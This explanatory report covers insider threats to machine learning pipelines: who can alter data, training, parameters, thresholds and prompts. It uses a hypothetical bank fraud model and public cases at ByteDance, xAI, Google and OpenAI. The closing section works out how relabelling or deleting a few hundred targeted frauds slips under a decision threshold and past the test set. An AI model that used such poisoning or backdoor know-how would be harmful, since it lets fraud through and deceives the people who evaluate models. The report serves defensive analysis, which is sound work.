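# Insider threats to machine learning systems: who can tamper with data, training, parameters and thresholds

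## Who counts as an insider, and what can each one change?

A machine learning system uses patterns learned from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use such systems to stop fraudulent payments, hospitals to read scans, and technology companies to answer questions in plain language. Each system depends on people with legitimate access to some part of it: those who collect and label the examples, write the training code, run the computers, test the result, set the confidence level at which the system acts, and handle the cases it flags. Security specialists call these people insiders. An insider who changes the system's behaviour without authority, or who hides the change, is tampering with it. Stealing a copy of a model is not tampering, because the original still works as before.

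A hypothetical bank uses a model to check 1,000,000 payments a day for fraud, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The model gives each payment a score between 0 and 1, and the bank holds every payment that scores 0.90 or more until a human reviews it. On a normal day the bank holds 2,000 payments, of which 800 are fraudulent. It therefore catches 80% of the fraud and lets the other 200 fraudulent payments through, and two in five of the payments its reviewers check are fraudulent.

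### Insiders, and outsiders with their passwords

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives a standard definition of an insider as any person who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. This includes employees, contractors, vendors and repair staff, as well as former employees whose accounts are still open. An insider can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), which argues that AI models inside an organisation pose the same risks as its staff, reduces the official US definitions to two elements, authorised access and an action that can do damage, whether intentionally or not. For tampering, access matters more than knowledge, because knowing a lot about an organisation isn't enough to let someone alter its model.

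Suppose the bank finds 500 known frauds labeled "legitimate" in its training data. The model will learn the same error from them no matter who put them there, and several kinds of people could have done so.

A careless labeller may have clicked through the batch without reading it. CISA splits careless insiders into the negligent, who know the rules and ignore them, and people who make a mistake, such as hitting the wrong key or falling for a phishing email. A malicious labeller changed the labels on purpose. CISA lists personal benefit and grievance as motives. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a proposal for what AI companies should disclose about the models they use in-house, adds misguided ideology and espionage or sabotage for a foreign state. A colluding labeller worked with someone outside, perhaps a fraud ring that pays by the batch. Contractors and vendors,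 whom CISA lists separately as third-party threats, can fall into any of these groups.

That list has no separate entry for the coerced insider, who changes the labels because somebody has threatened her family or threatened to reveal a secret. She acts knowingly, so she is not careless, but she wants neither gain nor revenge. The difference matters somewhat in practice, because a confidential way to report threats might have stopped her but would do nothing about a malicious colleague.

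The culprit may also be an outsider. Someone who steals a labeller's password is not an insider, because the bank never authorised him, but the log will show the labeller's name. Rex Booth is security chief of SailPoint, which sells software for managing accounts and identities. He says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account. His company profits from that difficulty, but the point doesn't depend on his word. Even specialists mix the categories: *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) builds one of its scenarios around "a malicious insider using compromised credentials". Limiting what an account can change works against every culprit in the list, including the thief, while background checks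 and staff training each work against only a few.

Booth goes further than official guidance and would also count AI agents as insiders. These agents are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out tasks such as editing code under their own accounts. The agency revised its longer Insider Threat Mitigation Guide in September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI concerns its use to manipulate or deceive, which is a different problem from an employee manipulating an AI system.

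*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, notes that insiders don't need the elaborate break-ins that outsiders must attempt first. Whatever their motive, insiders can go straight to data poisoning, which means adding, removing or altering training examples to change what a model learns. They can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger.

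### From payment records to a held payment

Engineers call the chain of steps behind a model its pipeline. At the bank, it starts with past payments. A data engineer turns each payment into a row of features, which are measurable properties such as the amount, the hour and the merchant's country. Each row needs a label, "fraud" or "legitimate", which comes from customers' complaints or, in doubtful cases, from a labeller who studies the payment. The labelled rows form the training data. The bank holds some of them back as a test set, to try the model on payments it has not learned from.

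A researcher then chooses the hyperparameters, the settings that people fix before training begins. One is the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes in response to each error. Another is the mixture of data sources, such as the share of examples from online shops and from cash machines. With one fraud in every thousand payments, a model that approved every payment would be right 99.9% of the time, so the researcher will probably also make a missed fraud count for more than a false alarm.

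Training starts from random numbers. The training code computes scores for a batch of payments, compares them with the labels, and adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the error, many thousands of times over. The numbers that remain at the end are the parameters, or weights, and they hold what the model has learned. In symbols:

θ = Train(*D*, *h*, *r*)

*s* = f(*x*, θ), and the bank holds payment *x* if *s* ≥ *t*

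Here *D* is the training data, *h* the hyperparameters, *r* the random choices made during training, and θ the parameters. A new payment *x* receives the score *s*, and *t* is the decision threshold, 0.90 in the example. An insider can alter *D*, *h*, the code of Train, θ after training, or *t*. The formula does not cover the reviewer's handling of a held payment, and a dishonest reviewer can defeat the system at that step with no technical skill.

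After training, an evaluator runs the new model on the test set, and a manager approves its release. The model then goes into a model registry, which stores model versions, and the bank's live servers fetch the current version from there. Monitoring software tracks the results. Every few weeks the bank retrains the model on fresh data, and reviewers' verdicts supply some of the new labels. A reviewer who knowingly releases fraudulent payments therefore lets money leave the bank immediately and also helps train the next model to classify similar payments as legitimate.

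Real systems have more parts than this sketch. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) uses Uber's and Google's platforms as models and counts 15 components, from the store of raw data to the monitoring of live performance. It also contrasts production pipelines with research pipelines, in which a data scientist works on one machine with a fixed dataset and runs every step by hand. A production pipeline runs on a cluster of computers, takes in live data, retrains often, and moves from step to step automatically.

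In the research setting, one person has access to everything. This matters mainly because, in the arrangement that Bitton and colleagues describe, the data scientist hands the trained model to the engineers who put it into production. In production, each person has access to less, and automatic checks look for odd data before each retraining. But once a change has passed those checks, the automation carries it to the live model without anyone else having to act.

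### What each role can read, write and approve

Bitton and colleagues sort attackers into eleven classes by what they can access. The broadest class has access to the whole pipeline. Six others cover access to the model, its predictions, the raw data, the training data, the labels, and the validation data. The remaining four fit outsiders better: having a substitute dataset that resembles the real one, sending queries that return a score, sending queries that return only a decision, and controlling what a sensor records, for instance by placing an object in front of a camera.

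The list is incomplete as a guide to insider risk. No class covers the decision threshold or the reviewer's verdict. The classes also don't separate read access from write access, although every poisoning attack in the same paper requires write access to the training dataset. And the list is organized by type of access rather than by job, so a manager can't use it to look up what a new contractor could do.

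A more recent scheme divides the parties around a pipeline into eight roles. It comes from *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey that organises a field's results. Data owners and data providers can poison the examples or use them to plant backdoors. A code provider, such as the maintainer of a shared software library, can insert malicious code, and a model provider can supply a model with a backdoor inside. The model trainer can tamper with the training configuration, the model owner with the finished model, and the service provider can put a tampered version into operation. The client, in this scheme, can only send queries and study the answers. The eight parties may belong to different companies, but the invented bank fills most of the roles itself.

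The table below breaks down access at the bank further, by job. The division is plausible, but real firms divide access differently, and a badly configured account may give someone much more access than their job requires.

| Role | Can read | Can write | Can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Payments in the labelling queue | Labels | Nothing formally, though many labels get no second look |
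| Data engineer | Raw records, features, labels | Training data, and the code that extracts and cleans it | New data sources |
| Researcher | Training data, code, parameters, test results | Training code, hyperparameters, new parameters through training | Colleagues' code changes |
| Platform administrator | Potentially every file on the platform | Storage, job schedules, access rights, model registry | Requests for access |
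| Evaluator | Model scores, test set | Test set, test code, test reports | Whether a model passes |
| Product or risk manager | Reports, fraud losses, complaints | Decision threshold, lists of exempt customers | Release of a model |
| Operator (payment reviewer) | Held payments and their scores | Verdicts, some of which become labels | Single payments |
| Executive | Summaries | Budgets, targets and deadlines; seldom a file | Launches, exceptions to policy |
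| Contractor | What the contracted job requires | The same as staff in that job | Usually nothing |
| Cloud staff | Machines and disks, so far as encryption leaves them legible | Hardware and the software layer beneath the bank's own | Maintenance on the provider's side |
| AI agent | Whatever its account permits | Code, data or settings, if its account permits | Code changes or alerts, where the bank delegates them |

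The right-hand column deserves as much attention as the one for writing. An evaluator cannot change the model's parameters, but she can pass a model she knows is corrupt, or quietly remove the test payments that would expose it. A risk manager can let more fraud through by changing a single threshold, and neither of them needs to understand how the model works.

One person can also hold several of the roles in the table. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of people who work with AI in industry, in which 17% said their team had fewer than three members and another 25.5% said three to five. In a team of that size, the data engineer, the researcher and the evaluator may well be the same person, who then writes the data, trains the model on it and certifies the result.

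### Reaching the model without touching it

The platform administrator's row understates the role's influence, because an administrator can change what a model learns without permission to open the training data. Suppose the bank's training program loads "the latest payments file" from the storage system, and the administrator controls which file has that name. If an edited copy replaces the original, the new model learns from the wrong examples, even though the data engineer's code is correct and the researcher's settings are the approved ones. Bitton and colleagues give this as a reason why conventional risk tools fall short. Such tools treat a training file like any other file on a machine, but altering it influences the model's decisions, which have effects far beyond the machine that stores the file.

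Insiders may also be able to tamper with the other end of the pipeline, through the model registry. Bank staff normally reach the model through an interface that accepts a payment and returns a score. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* points out that direct access to the registry bypasses this interface. Someone with that access may be able to put a model that was never meant for live use into production, and the registry would then serve the wrong version while working as designed.

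The problem also arises outside banking. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security in devices that connect the brain to a computer, describes attacks on the systems that store and retrain a model, rather than on the model or its inputs. An attacker who controls the registry can swap the model for another, while one who controls the retraining loop can make the device slightly less safe with each update, without any single update looking like an attack.

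Some people have indirect access that the bank would not think of. Whoever writes the labelling instructions can change thousands of labels by rewording one sentence about what counts as suspicious. Outside the bank, the maintainer of an open-source library can indirectly change any model whose training code imports it. Of the practitioners Grosse and colleagues surveyed, 88.8% used open-source code to develop their models, and 48.1% fine-tuned a model that someone else had trained, adapting it with their own data.

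### How many organisations keep their data and models closed

That survey ran from April to July 2023 and collected answers from 271 practitioners, most at companies headquartered in Europe or North America. Grosse and colleagues asked them whether third parties could access parts of the pipeline. For training data, 71.6% said it was not accessible and 6.6% said it was open. For the model, the figures were 75.5% and 7.7%. The rest chose controlled access or left the question blank. The researchers put the margin of error at about 6 percentage points, and all the answers are self-reported.

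Those numbers can mislead in a discussion of insiders because they measure how many organisations shut the public out, not how many of their own staff have access. A company in the 71.6% may have two people who can edit its training data, or two hundred. The answers are also three years old, and the survey left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the results describe the makers of fraud filters and medical classifiers better than today's language-model companies.

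Closed training data often came at least partly from public sources. Among respondents whose training data was inaccessible, 47.1% used no public data, but 10% got more than three quarters of their data from public sources. Locking the final dataset does not protect those firms from changes that strangers could have made to the material before it was copied.

The study's main criticism was that academic research overestimates what attackers can do. Of the 16 poisoning papers it compared with practice, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Few outsiders could do that to the systems in the survey. This criticism applies much less to insiders, for whom the same experiments can be realistic. The bank's data engineer can rewrite all of the training data, though the hard part is doing so unnoticed. Insiders also have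 more of the knowledge that some attacks require. The most demanding poisoning attacks that Bitton and colleagues review assume perfect knowledge of the target, including its algorithm, hyperparameters and training data. An outsider has to guess at these details, while a researcher on the project has direct access to them.

Newer evidence on how well companies defend against insiders is limited and second-hand. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* states that even leading AI developers have acknowledged they cannot currently defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

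### Insiders with accomplices

An accomplice can supply whatever access an insider lacks. A backdoor attack requires someone to plant the backdoor during training and someone to present the trigger later. In the 2023 survey, 6.6% of respondents left their training data open to third parties, but only 4.7% left open both the training data and the inputs of the running system, so few outsiders could have done both steps alone. At the bank, a data engineer could plant the backdoor and a friend with a payment card could present the trigger.

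To predict which attacks help each other, Duddu and colleagues distinguish two patterns. In the first, somebody interferes with training so that a later attack on the finished model works better. For example, a poisoner can add records that push the model to memorise its training examples. The model's scores for payments in its training data then differ more sharply from its scores for other payments, so an accomplice who can only send queries can tell more reliably whether a particular customer's payment was in the data. In the second, both attackers attack the finished model, and one gives the other what he has obtained, such as a working imitation of the model.

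Their rule predicts that one attack will help another if the first increases a factor that the second benefits from. They checked it against 40 earlier papers and then tried it on five combinations of attacks that nobody had tested. In four, the first attack helped the second, as the rule had predicted. The gains varied widely. Attackers guessing the proportion of men and women in a set of celebrity photographs were right 70% of the time using their own models and 98% of the time using imitations of the target model. Attempts to identify individual training records improved only slightly, and the improvement shrank when the attackers relied too heavily on reconstructed data.

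Only the fifth combination involved tampering. The rule correctly predicted that poisoning a model would not make it easier to copy, and poisoning in fact made it harder. On one image dataset, the copy agreed with the original on 66.55% of test images when the original was clean, and on about 40% at the lowest dose of poison. But that dose also cut the original's accuracy from 62% to 34%. A careful insider would choose a gentler attack, so the result is weak evidence about such insiders. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule rests on correlations, and they offer it as a heuristic without any guarantee.

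In their analysis, some insiders need no accomplice. Someone who has the model's parameters gains nothing from a partner who can steal an imitation of the model, and someone who has the training data doesn't need to infer it. Giving one account more access therefore reduces the number of people a plot requires, and with it the number who might reveal the plot.

### Why this differs from ordinary sabotage

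An insider who wants one merchant's frauds to go through could add a line to the bank's ordinary software that exempts that merchant. A colleague could find the line by reading the code or by comparing it with the previous version. If the insider instead teaches the fraud model the same exemption through its training data, a colleague can't find it by reading the parameters, because there may be millions of them and no single one stands for the merchant. Comparing the model with its previous version helps little, since honest retraining also changes nearly all the parameters. Comparison does reveal edits made after training has finished, because the file will no longer match the copy that the evaluator tested. If the tampering happened earlier, the file will still match, which shows only that the bank is running the model it trained.

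The bank also cannot simply retrain the model and look for a difference, because the random choices *r* in the formula mean that two honest runs on the same data can produce different parameters and slightly different scores. Clean models in Duddu and colleagues' experiments reached an average accuracy of 87.37% on one set of images, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points, and 62.24% on a harder set, with a standard deviation of 0.47 points. The lowest dose of poison reduced the first average to about 78%, a drop too large to mistake for chance. A drop of a few tenths of a point could be mistaken for normal variation between runs.

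In the fraud example, an insider can profit from a very small change. Suppose the tampering lets through 10 extra frauds a day, all from one merchant. Accuracy over the 1,000,000 daily payments falls by 0.001 percentage points, and the share of fraud that the bank catches falls from 80% to 79%. If each fraud has an independent 80% chance of detection, the daily catch varies around 800 with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 13, so a day with 790 is not unusual. Over 30 days, the shortfall grows to 300 frauds and the standard deviation to only about 69, so an analyst who checks the 30-day total should notice.

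She would then have to explain it, and an innocent explanation is always available. The patterns in live data shift over time, which engineers call concept drift, and Bitton and colleagues treat the resulting decline as a normal problem that production pipelines need regular retraining to correct. Fraudsters change their methods every month, so a bank that notices it is catching less fraud will probably blame them and retrain. If the poisoned examples are still in the training data, the new model will learn the exemption again. A separate count for each merchant would expose this particular scheme within days, once customers' complaints had come in. But the bank has many merchants, and an insider who knows which counts it keeps can choose a pattern that none of those counts isolates.

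## What insider cases are on record, and what do they show?

Most insiders in the public cases failed to hide the damage or never tried, unlike the bank's insider, who succeeds by keeping the losses too small to notice. Training jobs crashed, files vanished, or a chatbot's answers became strange enough to make the news. Courts have ruled on only some of these cases, and for the others the public has only the word of the company, the accused or his colleagues.

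### The intern at ByteDance

In August 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed Tian Keyu, an intern and Peking University student. He worked in its commercialisation technology team, where he could log in to machines that trained experimental models. According to TechNode, ByteDance alleged that he tampered with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. The company informed his university. When he kept denying the allegation, ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses, and a public apology.

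Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, had already put the damage much higher, at $10 million, and there were rumours that the case involved more than 8,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which companies train models. The journalists Mo and Goh reported that ByteDance called the rumours "seriously exaggerated" and said its business operations had not suffered. A company has reason to understate such damage in public, but even in court, where it has reason to overstate it, ByteDance claimed only about a ninth of $10 million.

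Two years later Tian, who had since raised nearly $30 million for an AI start-up, gave his own account on a podcast. 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, quotes him as saying he had OpenAI's GPT write a program that stopped or froze another intern's jobs. Chinese media call the affair a "poisoning", a word Tian rejects. If he only stopped jobs, he is technically right, because stopping a job doesn't change any training examples.

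Former colleagues replied almost at once with a long document that three of them backed by name. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), by the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技), compares the two accounts. The desk also looked up the three witnesses and found that all had been interns at ByteDance and that two were joint first authors on one of the affected projects. Those checks suggest the document is genuine, but not that everything in it is true.

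| | ByteDance, 2024 | Tian, 2026 | Former colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | June and July 2024 | About five times in some ten days | Four months |
| Target | One research project | One intern's jobs | LlamaGen, a research project on up to 100 GPUs, and then Goku, a much larger video-generation project |
| Method | Altered code | A program, run by hand, that stopped or froze jobs | Edits to the software that trains models |
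| Harm | None to official projects | Disruption to the targeted intern, and wasted time for others | Months of debugging by researchers and infrastructure staff |

In both accounts of Tian's motive, the quarrel was at least partly about who could use the machines, which is roughly what ByteDance alleged. Tian says he never lacked GPUs and acted because the other intern kept stopping people's programs while the team's leader did nothing. 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*, a Taiwanese news item relaying a Bloomberg report, says he shut down the other intern's project to free computing power for other researchers.

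The colleagues' document is the only detailed account of how the team found the tampering. On 30 July 2024, while investigating a failed training job, the team found odd edits in one machine's copy of PyTorch, a standard library for training models. The edits affected the DataLoader, the component that feeds training examples to the model. According to the login records, only Tian and the machine's owner had ever logged in to it. The next day the team searched Tian's personal folder and found code that seemed designed to disrupt training. Some of it dealt with how machines divide up the examples, and some with gradients, the corrections that training computes at each step. Because the edits were in an installed library, a colleague who read only the project's own code would probably have missed them.

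If the colleagues are right about the four months, the delay is easy to understand. When only a few machines out of many malfunction, the cause may be the hardware, data, settings or code, and testing each theory takes another training run. Because the faults came and went, a successful run after a repair didn't prove that the repair had worked. The colleagues also allege that Tian attended the meetings where the team discussed the faults. There he could have heard every theory and argued for the wrong ones, which an outside attacker could not have done.

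The colleagues' most serious allegation is separate and concerns VAR, an image-generation project that Tian was responsible for and that used more than a thousand GPUs. Tian put what he presented as VAR's trained model on an internal server for teammates to try. They claim that the model was really PixArt, an open-source image generator, and that the software silently added the word "City" to every request so that anyone who gave PixArt the same request would get a different picture. If this is true, the team was judging a substituted model and making decisions about a large project based on false results. Neither ByteDance nor Tian had responded to this allegation when 凤凰网科技 published it.

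The court of first instance found a breach of contract and awarded ByteDance 500,000 of the 8 million yuan it had claimed. It rejected the company's demand for an apology. According to news reports, Tian also forfeited all his wages as an intern. He says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of those wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so the award may already include the forfeited wages. He accepts the sum, but ByteDance has appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026.

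Tian has admitted interfering with a colleague's programs without permission. The claims about the four months, the second project and the substituted model come from his colleagues' document. They have first-hand knowledge, but they say they wrote it to warn investors about him.

### An engineer who needed disk space

The record is firmer for another Beijing case, because a court convicted the engineer, whom reports call only Wang, and a higher court dismissed his appeal. *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), from the Hong Kong news site 星島頭條, retells the case from material that China's top prosecution office released. Wang designed algorithms in a technology company's AI short-drama department. In July and August 2024 the department told staff three times to move their files from one server cluster to another, and warned that they would then lose the right to use the old one. Wang replied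 "received".

On 3 September he logged in to the old cluster with his old password, which still worked. He found nothing left in his own department's directory and tried to list the files in the AI games department's directory. When the system was slow to respond, he used top-level administrator rights to run a command deleting everything in that directory, and left work for the day.

The command ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff noticed and stopped it. By then it had erased 89 terabytes, including years of training material and the company's own models for turning text into 3D objects and for rendering images. Training stopped, and the department put its projects on hold while staff restored what they could. The company went to the police seven weeks after the deletion.

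Wang claimed he thought the files were no longer needed. But prosecutors found messages between him and a man called Gao, who worked in the same field. Wang had promised to let Gao secretly run models on the company's machines. More than a month after the deletion, Wang told Gao that he would dare to do it again. The prosecutors concluded that Wang had deleted the files to make space for Gao's model. In March 2026 the court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system, and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports the same sentence and calls the case Beijing's first criminal case over the destruction of an AI model.

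Wang apparently had no interest in what the models did, and he destroyed them to make room for something else. A record of his commands could show what he deleted and when, but his purpose became clear only from the private messages. The company announced that his department would lose access to the old cluster but left his account open, and that account could delete another department's files. Closing the account or narrowing its rights would have prevented the loss.

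The same mistake occurs with ordinary IT systems. *科技法治典型案例集*, a collection of 46 technology cases from Beijing's municipal government (中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室), includes a senior IT engineer, Lü, whose company laid him off in July 2022. Ten months later, he logged in from home on his phone with the administrator password he had used at work, changed the password, and deleted files and activity logs from a shared server. His colleagues discovered the loss the next morning, and the company spent more than 120,000 yuan recovering the data. Lü acted out of resentment at losing his job. He is the closest of the insiders described here to the image of the vengeful ex-employee, though his case did not involve machine learning.

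The police had recommended the charge that Wang later faced. But prosecutors found that Lü had deleted only backup data and logs and that the company's systems kept working, so they charged him instead with illegally controlling a computer system. He repaid the loss and pleaded guilty, and the court suspended his three-year sentence. Whether a system kept working is an awkward test for machine learning, because a tampered model may keep running normally while giving some wrong answers.

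### Two prompt changes at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed unapproved changes for two embarrassments in 2025 that involved Grok, its chatbot. The changes were to Grok's system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the company attaches to every conversation. In the notation used for the bank, the prompt is part of the input *x*, and the parameters θ stay as they were. Someone who can edit the prompt can therefore change the chatbot's behaviour for every user immediately, without training anything and with no more technical skill than it takes to write a sentence.

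In February, users inspecting xAI's openly available system prompts noticed an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources which said that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, confirmed that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had thought it would help, and had come from OpenAI and not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". The company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

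The instruction is well attested because anyone could read it, but the account of who wrote it and why comes only from xAI. The company had an obvious interest in blaming a newcomer, because the instruction protected its owner's reputation, and Babuschkin made a point of adding that Musk was not involved. Even if his account is accurate, it reflects poorly on the company's controls, since one person changed what Grok told the public, apparently without needing anyone's agreement, and users discovered the change.

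Babuschkin's verdict soon proved wrong. In May, Grok began producing responses about "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that violated its policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". xAI reversed the change and promised more checks on employees' ability to modify the prompt.

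By May, xAI had a review process for prompts, but somebody had bypassed it. Such a process works only if the system enforces two-person approval by refusing any change that nobody else has accepted. Publishing the prompt helped in February by letting outsiders review it, but only after the change was live. Publishing also works only for text that people can read, and they can't read a model's parameters.

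### Theft and eavesdropping

The best-known insider cases at American AI companies involve no known tampering, but they show what access people had and how long they could abuse it. In March 2024 the US Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. According to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), prosecutors believe he started in 2021, shortly after a Chinese AI start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. The Reuters report that mentions the verdict, carried by NDTV, does not name him, but the March 2024 arrest and the other details match Ding.

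By the prosecutors' dates, more than two years passed between the first theft and the indictment. Theft is hard to notice because it leaves the original unchanged. Ding needed only read access, so the case doesn't show that he could have altered a model at all, let alone done so unnoticed for two years.

The OpenAI case is even further from tampering. On 30 September 2026, the company's security team found a thumb-sized recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the set. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* reports that the company said it had used AI to identify the culprit, fired him, and referred the matter to the FBI. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer hired by OpenAI the previous year, and prosecutors charged him with illegally using a device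 to intercept conversations.

Some of the evidence is circumstantial. No camera filmed anyone installing the device, though footage from elsewhere in the building placed Alfozan near the room around that time. OpenAI then had a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it recorded him checking behind the television. Only executives and their assistants could book that room, and he had no authority to enter it. Investigators recovered no files from the memory card. His lawyer denies any foreign plot, points out that the charge is illegal recording, not acting as a foreign agent, and calls the allegations "wholly out of character". The case had not come to trial when these accounts appeared.

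OpenAI also said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. This is the company's own account, and it is weaker than a finding that nothing happened. Prosecutors do allege one use of legitimate access, in which Alfozan asked an AI tool for OpenAI staff which rooms the leadership used and which officials would probably meet Saudi ministers. A tool that searches every internal document an employee may open makes the same permissions much more useful to a spy, and presumably to a saboteur looking for the right file.

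### How much OpenAI's staff could see

The arrest prompted former employees to talk about security at OpenAI more generally. In the November 2026 Reuters report carried by NDTV, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anybody with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. This was because OpenAI kept most of its code in one enormous repository. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred snoops, but AI agents can now search that much material. The same people said that OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace messaging service.

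OpenAI disputed the implication more than the facts, replying that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository contains only part of its code and does not contain the model weights. The company also said it had restricted access to sensitive work, and one of the five people confirmed this. Another person familiar with the matter said a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026.

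Most of these complaints concern read access, while tampering requires write access. The complaint closest to tampering came from three people, who said that employees often modified internal tools and that OpenAI didn't always check the changes for security problems. These tools included the sandboxes, the closed-off environments in which researchers stress-test new models. The three were worried about outside attackers, but a sandbox altered by a colleague may also lead an evaluator to the wrong conclusion about a model, whether or not the colleague meant any harm. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

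When staff have wide access, anyone who steals a staff login gets it too. In July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security firm, used a rival company's model to help them break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they reached some internal systems, including the main repository. They reported the flaw to OpenAI, which thanked them. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that such problems persist because AI leaders care more about moving fast and "can't sacrifice velocity for security". This is one former employee's opinion, but it fits the account of staff who say they warned the leadership for years.

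### Why nobody can calculate a rate

The ByteDance affair, Wang's deletion and the two prompt changes make four known incidents in which insiders changed or destroyed part of an AI system. It is tempting to divide that number by the number of people who work on such systems and conclude that the danger is tiny. Suppose that *N* incidents occur among *M* people with write access, and that a fraction *q* of the incidents become public. The public then hears of *k* = *qN* incidents, whereas the rate is

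*N* / *M* = *k* / (*qM*)

With *k* = 4, the true number of incidents is 8 if half of them become public, and 400 if one in a hundred does. Nobody knows *q* or has counted *M*.

*q* is probably small, because someone has to notice the tampering, recognise it as deliberate and tell the public. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios that insiders are hard to catch "short of having a camera that is always watching employees". Even a camera like the one OpenAI put in its conference room would not have caught an edit to a software library. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official who advises companies, said that some smaller firms "just haven't thought about it at all". Such a firm may not keep the login records that led ByteDance's team to a suspect.

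Companies that catch an insider have little reason to announce it, because an announcement invites questions about the product and about the managers who granted the access. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but made no public statement until October, when rumours were already spreading. The most detailed allegations appeared only after he had become a well-funded founder. The press learned of Wang's deletion almost two years after it happened, when prosecutors publicised the conviction.

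The fraction also depends on the method. A crashed training run, 89 terabytes of missing data and a chatbot that suddenly keeps returning to one topic all attract attention. None of the four incidents involved a few hundred wrong labels, a backdoor or a slightly higher decision threshold. An organisation would be least likely to notice these changes, so their absence from the record is weak evidence that they are rare.

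The count of four is debatable. Tian's conduct could count as one incident, as the five he admits to, or as a campaign against two projects. The February prompt change might not count if the employee was allowed to edit the prompt and used bad judgement. For both xAI incidents, the only evidence that the change was unauthorised comes from xAI, which had to explain it.

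## How can someone with access to the training data change what a model learns?

No public insider case is known to have involved data poisoning, so the evidence on it comes from experiments in which researchers poison their own models and measure the result. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) also knew of no public backdoor attack on a model in commercial use when they published *Mithridates*, a method for measuring how well a training pipeline resists backdoors.

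### Wrong labels and missing payments

A fraud model learns, roughly speaking, what share of each kind of payment carried the label "fraud" in its training data. Call that share *p*. Suppose the bank's researcher made a missed fraud count 81 times as much as a false alarm. A model flexible enough to fit the data closely will then give such a payment the score

*s* = 81*p* / (81*p* + 1 − *p*)

which reaches the bank's threshold of 0.90 exactly when *p* is 10%. An insider who wants one kind of fraud to go through therefore has to push its apparent share below one in ten.

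Say the bank trains its model on 100 days of payments, which include 100,000 frauds. Of these payments, 2,000 are small late-night payments to one merchant, and half of those are fraudulent.

| What the insider does | Share of these payments labelled "fraud" | Score | Does the bank hold them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.99 | Yes |
| Relabels 850 of this merchant's frauds as legitimate | 7.5% | 0.87 | No |
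| Relabels 850 frauds chosen at random from all 100,000 | 49.6% | 0.99 | Yes |
| Deletes 900 of this merchant's frauds | 9.1% | 0.89 | No |

The 850 wrong labels make up less than 0.001% of the training payments. When they are concentrated on one merchant, the model lets through every late-night fraud there, but the same number scattered at random has no effect the bank could measure. The number of wrong labels in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to the harm.

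The insider would have to relabel tens of thousands of frauds to damage the model generally. If she relabelled half of all the frauds, every kind of payment with a true fraud share between 10% and 20% would fall below the threshold, and the bank would soon notice its losses. Wrong labels can also be targeted, as the table shows, although *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on models that handle images as well as text, associates them with general damage and backdoors with targeted misbehaviour.

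The evaluator may miss the blind spot even if she examines this merchant. The bank takes its test set from the same labelled rows as its training data, so if the insider changed the labels before the split, the test set also contains false labels. A model that lets these frauds through would then appear to be right.

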